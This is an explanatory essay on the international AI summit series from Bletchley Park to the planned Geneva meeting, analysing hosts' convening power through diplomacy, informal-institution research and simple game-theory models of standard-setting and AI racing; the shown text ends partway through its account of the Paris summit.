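# AI summits and the convening power of their hosts

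## What the AI summits are and why there are so many forums

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. The series has no founding treaty or fixed membership. Each host draws up the guest list, proposes the subject and circulates a text for the others to endorse, but no guest has to do what the host wants.

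### Summits, sherpas and declarations

In diplomacy a summit is a meeting of heads of state or government, usually with an agenda that officials have settled in advance. The word came into general use with the Geneva meeting of 1955. The AI summits fit this definition only loosely. The New Delhi summit had more than twenty heads of state but also included a trade exhibition with over 300 stands, and the Swiss mainly want ministers responsible for AI, rather than heads of state, at the Geneva AI summit. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, thinks this will make the discussions more concrete, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026).

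Leaders spend a day or two together at most, which is too short to write anything, so each appoints a sherpa, an official who negotiates the summit's text and results beforehand. The name comes from the Himalayan people who guide climbers to the top. The G20, the group of large economies, describes its sherpas as the leaders' personal representatives, who oversee the negotiations and work out the points on the agenda. They have a good deal of influence but cannot make the final decision. When India chaired the G20 in 2023, the sherpas spent three days in the historic city of Hampi on a draft of the leaders' declaration for the September summit. That session was one of more than 200 preparatory meetings in around 60 cities, according to International Business Times' *G20 Sherpas*.

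AI summits follow the same routine on a smaller scale. Before the Paris summit, a working group on governance met for seven months, co-chaired by Abhishek Singh of India and Henri Verdier of France. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups as members, and describes the group's task as finding points of consensus. Seven working groups prepared for the New Delhi summit, each with an Indian chair and co-chairs from other countries.

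The text of a summit declaration is nearly finished before the leaders arrive. On 10 February 2026, eight days before the date on the New Delhi declaration, EU delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The version that India published after the summit differs from this draft in little besides spelling and grammar. The draft ended with the placeholders "A", "B" and "C" where the endorsing countries would be listed. That list was still open during the summit, when India's technology minister told reporters that he expected at least 70 signatories, according to TIME.

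A text of this kind is a declaration, which governments endorse but which has no legal force, unlike a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. Governments can join a declaration with very little ceremony, as New Zealand did in October 2024, when it signed up to the Bletchley text almost a year after the meeting. Because nothing in a declaration is enforceable, negotiators care a great deal about verbs. At Bletchley the governments "resolved" to cooperate on the risks of the most capable AI systems. In New Delhi they mostly "took note of" frameworks or "recognised" them, and in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a few pages. A declaration can still have an effect through embarrassment, habit or persuasion, since other governments can publicly hold a signatory to its words.

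Convening power is the ability to bring parties together and shape what they discuss, without authority to command them. A host uses it when choosing whom to invite, what to put on the agenda, which draft to put forward and when to meet. Governments that want to host tend to advertise their convening power. In 2023 Britain called itself "well-placed to convene" because its AI industry ranked third in the world, behind the United States and China. By contrast, participants at a Zurich roundtable on the Geneva meeting credited Switzerland with "trusted convening" and explicitly not with scale, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026).

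### How the series began and where it has gone

The AI summits go back to 7 June 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced during a visit to Washington to see President Biden that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The week before, dozens of leading experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity in ways similar to pandemics or nuclear war. In May, the leaders of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, had agreed in Hiroshima that they wanted a shared approach, and Sunak had received the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes these events and also promotes British industry. It mentions an AI sector worth £3.7 billion to the economy and a new European headquarters for the software company Palantir, and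 claims that leaving the EU let Britain move faster. Industrial promotion was therefore present alongside safety from the first day, although critics complain that later hosts turned the summits into trade fairs.

Britain organised the meeting in under five months. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, presented it to the UN General Assembly in September, but the UN had no part in running it. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed a declaration at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) ends with the sentence "We look forward to meeting again in 2024", which made the British event the first in a series.

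| Date | City | Official name | Host and co-host | Text adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, near London | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
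| 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi | India AI Impact Summit 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Switzerland | Planned: a joint declaration |
| 2028 | – | – | United Arab Emirates | – |

The Seoul summit produced more than one agreement. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU agreed the leaders' declaration on the first day, with an annex on cooperation in AI safety science, and a larger group of ministers agreed a separate statement on the second. People sometimes use "the Seoul Declaration" to mean all of these documents.

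Rösti announced the dates of the Geneva summit in July 2026. In August the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and put the cost of the main event at about six million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit, to bring in high-level participants and prepare results. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reported that Rösti wants a joint declaration that the next host can develop further. The Swiss president named the United Arab Emirates as that host when he confirmed Geneva as the 2027 location at the New Delhi summit.

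The summits' official names changed from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", and their size and purpose changed too. About 100 people took part at Bletchley and over 1,000 in Paris. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) puts the figure for New Delhi at 600,000, but that number is hardly comparable with the others because New Delhi also held a public exhibition, and most of the people counted were presumably visitors to it. The summits began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, and by 2026 they also served to showcase the host's technology industry.

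### Many forums, none in charge

Other forums were already working on AI when Sunak made his announcement, and he promised to build on three of them: the G7, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) and the Global Partnership on AI. A year later, in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders added the UN and its bodies, the G20 and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states. In Paris the signatories also acknowledged the work of UNESCO, the African Union and the EU, and looked forward to four more international gatherings on AI: a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit.

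Specialists call this spread of AI governance over many forums "fragmentation". The forums have different members, aims and rules, and none ranks above the others. They fall into four kinds.

- Universal: the United Nations, where every member state has a seat, and which held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026.
- Clubs of states: the G7, the G20, the OECD and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), which mostly issue principles and codes for their own members and anyone who cares to follow.
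- Treaty: the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which commits the states that ratify it to respect human rights and prevent discrimination.
- Groups led by one great power: the circles of partner governments that China and the United States have each begun to gather around their own approach.

The AI summits belong to none of the four. Countries attend as guests rather than members, and companies attend too, which gives the summits a reach that the clubs lack. France belongs to the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Council of Europe, so its diplomats could discuss AI all year without attending a summit. China and Kenya are outside the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, and Kenya is not a G20 member in its own right. Both countries attended the Bletchley summit and endorsed the texts from Paris and New Delhi.

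Governments know the overlap is wasteful. In the Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), participants pledged to align existing efforts, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication". In the same statement they launched a platform for public interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and called for a network of observatories on jobs. Each may well be useful, but it is easier to start something new at a summit than to persuade an existing body to change its work or close.

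No single body has taken charge of AI, partly because the leading developers are in the United States and China, which together hold roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. A world regulator that excluded both countries would have little to regulate. To include them, each government would have to accept rules, and perhaps inspections, in which its main rival had a say, and neither seems close to doing so. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* recounts that the US delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI altogether but still signed the declaration. It could do both without contradiction only because the declaration is not binding.

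Speed is another part of the answer, though I would not lean on it as hard as officials do.

Treaties take years to negotiate and ratify, while AI systems change in months. At Bletchley, governments defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", so the term covers different systems every year. A treaty that listed particular systems or abilities would be out of date before it came into force. But other fast-moving fields have international rules. In Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, points to nuclear energy, dangerous chemicals and banking, where regulators have negotiated rules for large banks in Basel for over fifty years. The speed of change in AI explains why a detailed treaty would be a poor tool, but not why states have not set up a standing body that could revise its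 own rules.

To create a new body, governments would have to agree on its purpose, and they do not. The Bletchley governments worried about "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and their declaration uses the word "risk" throughout. The New Delhi declaration never uses the word, and its main concern is that poorer countries should get access to AI and its benefits. Rösti presented a third view at the UN dialogue in July 2026, speaking for some forty countries that want human rights at the centre. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as the threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Some of the contrast between Bletchley and New Delhi reflects the hosts' preferences, since many governments, including Britain, China, India and the United States, endorsed both texts. So the disagreement is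 less about whether each problem exists than about which should come first, and a government would have to settle that before it gave a new body money and powers.

In the absence of such a body, a willing host can at least bring the parties together, and so far many have volunteered. But impatience with the results is growing. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that in October 2026 Swiss members of parliament from every political group called on their government to put extreme risks at the centre of the Geneva summit and to aim for verifiable results, saying that being a good host was not enough. Andrey, one of them, observes that some summits end with a group photo and few change the course of events. It is an open question whether the parties act differently after a summit than they would have if they had stayed at home.

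## What gives a host the power to convene

A host cannot fine a government that stays away or expel one that ignores what it signed, yet governments came to Bletchley Park at short notice. International relations scholars explain this kind of influence partly by the type of institution a summit is, and partly with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

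### Institutions without staff

Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, define an informal intergovernmental organisation as a group of three or more states whose senior representatives meet repeatedly, with explicitly shared expectations but without a treaty or a secretariat. They list 149, starting with the Concert of Europe, which the great powers set up in 1815 to manage the aftermath of the Napoleonic Wars. Since 1990, according to Manulak and Snidal in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, the number of informal organisations has grown from 27 to over 140, while the number of formal ones has grown only from 320 to 340.

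States favour informal organisations on subjects where they guard their independence, such as security. Vabulas and Snidal find that 32% of informal organisations deal with security, compared with 4% of formal ones. In an informal organisation, governments can cooperate without creating a bureaucracy that might develop its own aims, and they can talk frankly because nobody has to record a vote.

The AI summits fit the definition fairly well. Vabulas and Snidal leave one-off conferences out of their count, so Bletchley alone would not have qualified, but the second meeting in Seoul made it a series. The G7 started in a similar way, as the leaders who met at Rambouillet in 1975 did not intend to meet again. Companies attend the AI summits too, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still set the agenda, conduct the negotiation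 and control what happens afterwards in AI forums that include companies and civil society.

An organisation with no staff still needs somebody to send the invitations and write the drafts. The country chairing the G20 supplies a temporary secretariat, and the host does the same at the AI summits. Much of a host's influence comes from doing this work, which gives it control of five things.

- The date: ministers who know when they will be on stage want something to announce by then, so the date acts as a deadline for their officials.
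- The guest list: an invitation gives a government standing, and every acceptance gives the others another reason to come.
- The agenda: a government has to work out a position on each item, including items it would have ignored at home.
- The first draft: a guest who dislikes a sentence has to ask for its removal and explain why, while sentences that nobody objects to stay in.
- Publicity: a leader who brings good news gets a large audience for it, and one who refuses to sign has to answer questions about that.

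A host who uses these well can change what each guest expects the others to do. Whether that is enough depends on the problem the guests are trying to solve, as two small games show.

### Agreeing on a standard

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet a stranger if the two could not communicate beforehand. Many of his students chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. He called such an answer a focal point, a solution that each person expects the other to pick because it stands out.

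When people need to coordinate and no option stands out, an outsider can suggest one. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the example of a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing the cars. The drivers obey because the jam clears faster if they do, even for the driver who has to wait longest.

Suppose two governments must each choose a standard for testing AI models, A or B. Government 1 already uses A, Government 2 already uses B, and each would like to keep its own. If the standards match, companies can test once and sell in both countries. If they do not match, neither government gains anything. In each cell of the table, the first number is Government 1's gain and the second is Government 2's.

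| | Government 2 chooses A | Government 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Government 1 chooses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Government 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both choose A, neither wants to change alone. Government 2 would rather have B, but switching by itself would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0. The same holds in reverse if both choose B. So there are two stable results, and the governments cannot tell from the payoffs alone which to expect.

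If the two governments have to guess, the balanced strategy is for each to pick its own favourite three times out of five. They then match only 48% of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average. Suppose instead that a host announces the summit will work with standard A. Government 2 expects Government 1 to follow, so it chooses A and gets 2, since choosing B would get it 0. It may well dislike the outcome, but it has done better than the 1.2 it could expect from guessing, and nobody had to threaten it.

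The host in this game can be biased, within limits, and still be followed. Schelling observes that the white line down the middle of a road could lie some way to one side before drivers on the narrow half gained by ignoring it. Timing also helps the host. In one of Schelling's examples, a couple argue by telephone about where to have dinner, and the wife wins by saying where she is going and hanging up. A host who circulates a text shortly before the summit has some of the same advantage.

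The host's suggestion only works, however, if the governments accept the same host. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* makes this point about arbitrators. A recognised arbitrator can decide who owns a piece of property, with no enforcement beyond people's wish to avoid a damaging fight, but the loser will want to try a different arbitrator. So the parties also have to agree on whose decision is final. Governments have not agreed on this for AI. If the summit names A and another forum names B, the governments still have a coordination problem, because each has to guess which forum the other will follow.

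Governments also differ from strangers in New York because they can talk, and they may talk for years. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this as a war of attrition, in which each state holds out in the hope that the other will give way. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the shares of the total benefit that a state gets from its better and its worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose while they have no agreement, apart from the benefit they are missing, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In the standards game the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the states have no such losses, so c₁ and c₂ are zero and the average delay is 1/(4r). At a discount rate of 10% a year, the two governments would argue for two and a half years on average, and at 5% for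 five years.

More patient governments argue longer, because a better deal that will last for decades is worth waiting for. A host can prevent much of this delay by naming a standard and a date.

### Agreeing to hold back

In the second game, each government decides whether to restrain its AI developers or let them race. If both restrain them, each gets 3. If only one does, that government gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both let them race, each gets 2.

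| | Government 2 restrains | Government 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Government 1 races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Government 1 does better by racing whatever Government 2 does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Government 2 doesn't race, and 2 instead of 1 if Government 2 does. The same is true for Government 2. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither raced.

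In this game, a host changes nothing by naming mutual restraint as the good result. If Government 1 believes the host and expects Government 2 to restrain its developers, Government 1 can get a payoff of 4 by racing. Everyone at the summit can sincerely agree that mutual restraint would be better and still race afterward.

Repetition can change this. Suppose that the governments play the game round after round, with no known last round, and that each will race for ever once it catches the other racing. Let w be the weight that a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. If w is 0.9, a gain next round is worth nine-tenths of the same gain now. A government that keeps its word gets 3 every round, which is worth 3/(1 − w) in total. A government that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every round after that, worth 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Restraint pays if

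3/(1 − w) ≥ 4 + 2w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2w, so w must be at least 1/2.

This assumes that the other government discovers the cheating straight away. If it takes two rounds, the cheat collects 4 twice, and restraint pays only if

3/(1 − w) ≥ 4 + 4w + 2w²/(1 − w)

This simplifies to w² ≥ 1/2, so the weight must now be at least about 0.71. If discovery takes five rounds, it must be at least about 0.87, and if nobody ever discovers the cheating, no weight is enough. Fearon finds the same pattern in a more general model, where agreements are easier to enforce when states can detect and respond to breaches faster.

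How much weight a government gives the future also depends on whether it expects another round. A government that expects a decisive winner in AI within a few years has little reason to fear retaliation after that.

Permanent retaliation is the harshest response possible in this game, and sustaining restraint with a milder one would require governments to put at least as much weight on the future. Schelling is wary of enforcement between states in general, because it needs "some authority somewhere to punish or coerce" and a way to tell when punishment is due. Disarmament talks had neither. An annual summit makes future rounds more certain and gives governments an occasion to accuse each other, but ministers there cannot see what a laboratory is training. A meeting can solve the standards game by itself, but sustaining restraint in the racing game also requires someone to monitor the developers.

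Myerson describes one way a meeting can help with restraint. In his example, two players face a prisoners' dilemma once, so a promise to behave well would normally be worthless. But they then play a second game with two stable results, one good and one bad, and can agree to settle on the good one only if both behaved well in the first. Cheating gains a player 20 in the first game and loses 30 in the second, so the players stay honest if payoffs in the second game count for more than two-thirds as much to them as payoffs in the first. Governments could do something similar by making restraint the condition for something they all want later, such as recognition of each other's tests, but they would still need to know who had cheated.

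Not every AI problem is purely a coordination game or purely a prisoners' dilemma. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticized scholars for treating the prisoners' dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Fearon goes further and argues that states nearly always face both problems, because they have to agree on terms and then stick to them. Two governments that have settled on testing standard A may each still be tempted to go easy on their own companies. If states expect that nobody will enforce a deal, they have little reason to bargain seriously over it, and one of them may as well concede with no intention of keeping its word. Quick agreement on a declaration can therefore mean that the host did its job well, or that the guests did not expect the text to constrain them.

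### Working through willing intermediaries

A host has no inspectors, but it can look for others who can do some of the monitoring. In *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) call this orchestration, in which a government or organisation enlists a third party that shares its goal and takes part voluntarily. They contrast it with delegation, in which a principal grants an agent authority under a contract and can revoke it. An orchestrator has only softer means, such as money, guidance and public endorsement. In *Concert Governance*, Hagebölling (2021) argues that informal bodies such as the G7 and G20 steer much of world politics this way, including finance and technology regulation.

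Summit hosts also use orchestration. Britain persuaded scientists to write an international report on the risks of advanced AI. In Seoul, governments got companies to promise to present their frameworks for managing risk at the next summit, in Paris (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*). The hosts did not command the scientists or the companies, and neither arrangement needed a parliament's approval. Abbott and colleagues count not needing that approval as one reason orchestration appeals to democratic governments, since the people who could block a formal grant of powers often do not notice until the work is under way.

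An orchestrator's weakness is that it has to choose partners who share its goals, and those partners may not be capable. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors supported multi-ethnic organisations that wanted reconciliation, but these had little influence because they refused to take sides. The equivalent in AI would be an auditor who is keen to inspect models but has no access to them.

Capable partners can also become independent of the host. Abbott and colleagues describe how European governments helped their banks grow into national champions after 1992, but many of the biggest lobbied for European supervision once they no longer depended on their home markets. A host that promotes its own AI companies in the hope of steering them later could well lose influence over them in the same way.

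In the racing game, a host can therefore get cheating discovered sooner if it finds skilled testers and the developers let them in, but it cannot force the developers to do so.

### What each host has brought

Britain's main asset was knowledge of the technology. In June 2023 Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models for research, and a week before the summit he announced an AI safety institute, a government body to test such models. Visiting ministers could learn things at Bletchley that few of their own officials knew. Velasco and colleagues think the early summits benefited from hosts who understood advanced AI safety, and warn that later summits may not have such hosts.

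Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, so developers had commercial reasons to want good relations with Seoul. South Korea also shared the hosting with Britain, which gave it access to people who had run the previous summit. Velasco and colleagues see this kind of continuity as an advantage of joint hosting. However, two hosts who disagree can block each other.

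The host in Paris, Emmanuel Macron, was a president with wide powers and a strong personal interest in AI. On the eve of the summit he announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, which gave investors and company heads a good reason to come.

India has close ties with governments that have few ties with each other. It belongs to BRICS with China, and to the Quad, a security partnership, with the United States, Japan and Australia. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as an attempt to present India as an alternative to the United States and China in technology, with an emphasis on developing countries and practical uses in health, energy and education.

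Neutrality and trust were among Switzerland's most frequently named strengths in GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), which combines the views of the Zurich roundtable with 52 written submissions. Some respondents preferred the term "structural credibility", which they thought Switzerland had earned through institutions such as its financial regulator and central bank. The organisers had asked what Switzerland was good at, so the criticism is more informative than the praise. Participants said that Switzerland lacks investors willing to fund its inventions, and some pointed to a shortage of computing power certified for regulated work.

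Velasco and colleagues recommend neutral venues because these help secure the participation of the major AI powers, but they offer no evidence for this from the summits themselves. Britain and France are both US allies, yet China endorsed the Bletchley declaration and the Paris text. The United States sent its vice president to Paris but declined to sign. South Korea, also a US ally, is the one case that fits the advice, since China was not among the ten countries behind the leaders' declaration there. Both powers signed in New Delhi, although India is not neutral towards China, with which it has a border dispute.

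I think a host's capability has done more than its neutrality to get people to attend. Four summits are too few to settle the matter, though, especially as the US administration changed between the second and the third, and the texts changed as well. Part of the reason capability matters more may be that ministers and the heads of the leading AI companies each want to be where the other group is, so a host needs a few early acceptances to convince everyone else that the summit will be well attended. It helped that Sunak announced the British summit during a visit to the US president.

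Neutrality may matter more after the guests arrive, because a government will more readily accept a compromise from a host it does not suspect of working for its rival. Geneva will be the first real test, though Russia has rejected Swiss neutrality since Switzerland adopted EU sanctions in 2022.

### Why governments volunteer

Hosting is expensive and the guests may refuse to sign, so governments need reasons of their own to do it, such as prestige and business. Chatham House notes that posters of Prime Minister Modi stood every few hundred metres around the New Delhi venue. India also worries that automation will hurt its outsourcing industry, and the summit let it display AI models that Indian developers had trained on Indian data and hosted on an Indian cloud. In Switzerland, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace suggest that summit preparations could make investors more aware of Swiss business opportunities.

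A host may also want to keep or change its position in the world. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts*, argue that established powers use informal organisations to preserve their privileges while adapting to new conditions, and that rising powers use them to seek a larger share of influence. Britain fits the first description well, and India the second.

These motives can also be useful. Velasco and colleagues credit much of the high-level commitment so far to each host's freedom to shape the summit around its own priorities, and they fear that rigid rules would discourage future hosts. Schelling likewise saw a mediator as another player with its own interests, and expected the others to tolerate some favouritism.

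How much harm a host's own interests do depends on what the guests need from the summit. If they need a common standard, a host that favours its own industry's version is a nuisance, but the guests are still better off with that standard than with none. If they need restraint, someone has to press the companies for access and say publicly when one of them has broken its word. A host government that hopes the same company will build a data centre in its country has good reason to leave that to someone else.

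## Choosing the guests and the subject

A host has to choose a summit's subject and its guests, and each choice affects the other. If the subject is the most dangerous abilities of the most advanced AI models, a dozen companies and the governments that oversee them can cover most of it. Adding jobs, culture and public services gives trade unions, artists and labour ministries a good claim to attend too. The guests also influence the subject, because they usually want their own concerns on the programme. Britain and France, which hosted summits fifteen months apart, made nearly opposite choices.

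### Bletchley Park, small and narrow

Britain restricted its summit to frontier AI. Before the event, the UK Government argued that these systems were changing so quickly and unpredictably that their risks needed urgent international discussion. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to plan the summit, announced a limit of around 100 guests because Bletchley Park is a small venue and he wanted a focused meeting, far smaller than the UN climate conferences. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but Clifford said he would only admit companies building the most powerful models. He denied that this was meant to "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. The point was to scrutinise the firms whose systems might be dangerous, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023).

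The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park exceeded its guest limit. The official guest list, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries: 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, 27 governments and seven international organisations. It includes Salesforce, Sony and the trade association techUK as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Half of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) put attendance at about 150, so the usual figure of 100 is the planned attendance.

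The first day consisted mainly of eight roundtables. According to the programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), four of them dealt with risks: people misusing AI for biological or cyber attacks, sudden leaps in what models can do, humans losing control of them, and damage to society through bias, crime or election interference. The other four asked what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. Only a closing panel on education dealt mainly with AI's benefits.

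The small format probably made it easier for guests to suggest ideas that went well beyond what they signed. Some suggested presuming a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, so that it would have to pass through "gates" before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. In the chair's summary, the UK Government did not say who made these proposals and left them for future summits. The guests disagreed about which risks should come first, and many wanted governments to address frontier risks and present harms at the same time.

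The invitation to China caused a row in Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, urged him to cancel it. She said the Chinese state used technology to oppress its people, and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought the invitation made Britain look weak. Sunak replied that no serious strategy for AI was possible without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Forrest and Devlin (2023) report in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* that even some Conservatives who wanted a tougher line on China welcomed the decision.

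Truss had a point about agreements to hold back, since a rival's promise is of little use unless somebody can check it. But the Bletchley governments were mostly agreeing to study risks together, and a government gains little by breaking that kind of promise. The bigger danger, raised by a more sympathetic MP, was that China would learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening session. According to Reuters, he said countries of any size had an equal right to develop and use AI, and called on governments to share knowledge of it. The Chinese delegation also asked for more representation for developing countries in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. China endorsed the declaration the same day. Britain had also invited the Chinese Academy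 of Sciences and two of China's largest technology companies, Alibaba and Tencent.

On the second day, Sunak met a small group of leaders or their deputies from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the EU. Ten companies and laboratories joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the group agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China, Alibaba, Tencent or any government from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East among the participants.

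Dowden, Sunak's deputy, had said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries", so it might not be appropriate for China to join them. The Chinese science ministry then announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, although he did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. The British government would not comment. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, was due to chair a session for ministers while Sunak met the leaders, so Wu may have attended that one. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) lists possible reasons for the silence: Wu was junior to the other participants, Britain may have wanted to present a united front, and China did not back the agreement on testing.

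By splitting the days, Britain got China's signature on a general text and a more specific agreement among its allies. The specific agreement left out the country that mattered most after the United States, though this may have been the only way to get it. Sunak's invitation also had a lasting benefit. China regards itself as a founding member of the AI summits, which it does not in the case of the G7 or the OECD, according to Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published by the research organisation GovAI. (This is Ben Clifford, not the summit's planner.)

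Civil society groups objected to both the guest list and the subject. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, organised an open letter to Sunak. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, including Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote dangers while workers were already being fired by algorithm and loan applicants unfairly profiled. They also complained that the companies building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules.

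The Bletchley guest list included civil society groups such as the AI Now Institute, which signed the letter, and Mozilla's charitable foundation. But it included no trade unions, and it left out Amnesty and the British rights group Liberty. The signatories called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", which seems about right.

The UK Government responded that it had held extensive talks with companies, countries and international bodies before the summit. The Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK also hosted discussions beforehand. A separate series of events, the AI Fringe, covered subjects outside the summit's scope and gave a platform to groups often left out of such debates. Critics could speak at these events, but trade unionists could not use them to argue with the heads of AI companies in front of ministers.

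South Korea kept Britain's format. According to Velasco and colleagues, the same governments took part in Seoul, with a day for ministers and a virtual session for the group of leaders from Bletchley's second day. Sunak's guest list for that day in November 2023 therefore largely determined who agreed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

### Paris, large and wide

France organised its summit around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and the global governance of AI. In preparation, more than 800 people from governments, companies, universities and charities met regularly in groups from the summer of 2024, and some 100 events took place around the world, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. The two official days ended a week that also included two "Science Days", a "Cultural Weekend" and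 dozens of side events.

The new name reflected a change of purpose. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, "Action" meant getting people and businesses to adopt AI, and Macron wanted to convey optimism rather than caution. Banners in the main hall, the Grand Palais, promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". France also had a democratic argument for the wider subject. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers reported that people around the world had told them they wanted to help design and govern AI services, not just passively consume them. A summit on frontier risk alone would have offered these people little.

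The wide subject suited investors too. On top of the €109 billion that Macron announced for France, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced an investment fund. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, which the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for the British defence think tank RUSI, puts that fund at €200 billion. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, also for RUSI, instead gives €150 billion from European companies and €58 billion from the Commission. Both accounts probably include much of the same money, counted differently. Campos and Touzet call the summit a successful fundraiser, although they dislike almost everything else about it.

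On the second day JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates that he was not there to talk about AI safety. He attacked countries that wanted to impose burdensome regulation and presented the United States as the partner of choice for AI. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement.

Before the summit, Dennis and colleagues at GovAI described safety as a core component of the theme on trust, and thought that the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley, would probably be presented in Paris. It was, but according to Ó hÉigeartaigh the report was discussed in "a back room". Companies had promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the official programme had no session to follow this up. Participating organisations hastily arranged their own presentations in hotels around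 the city.

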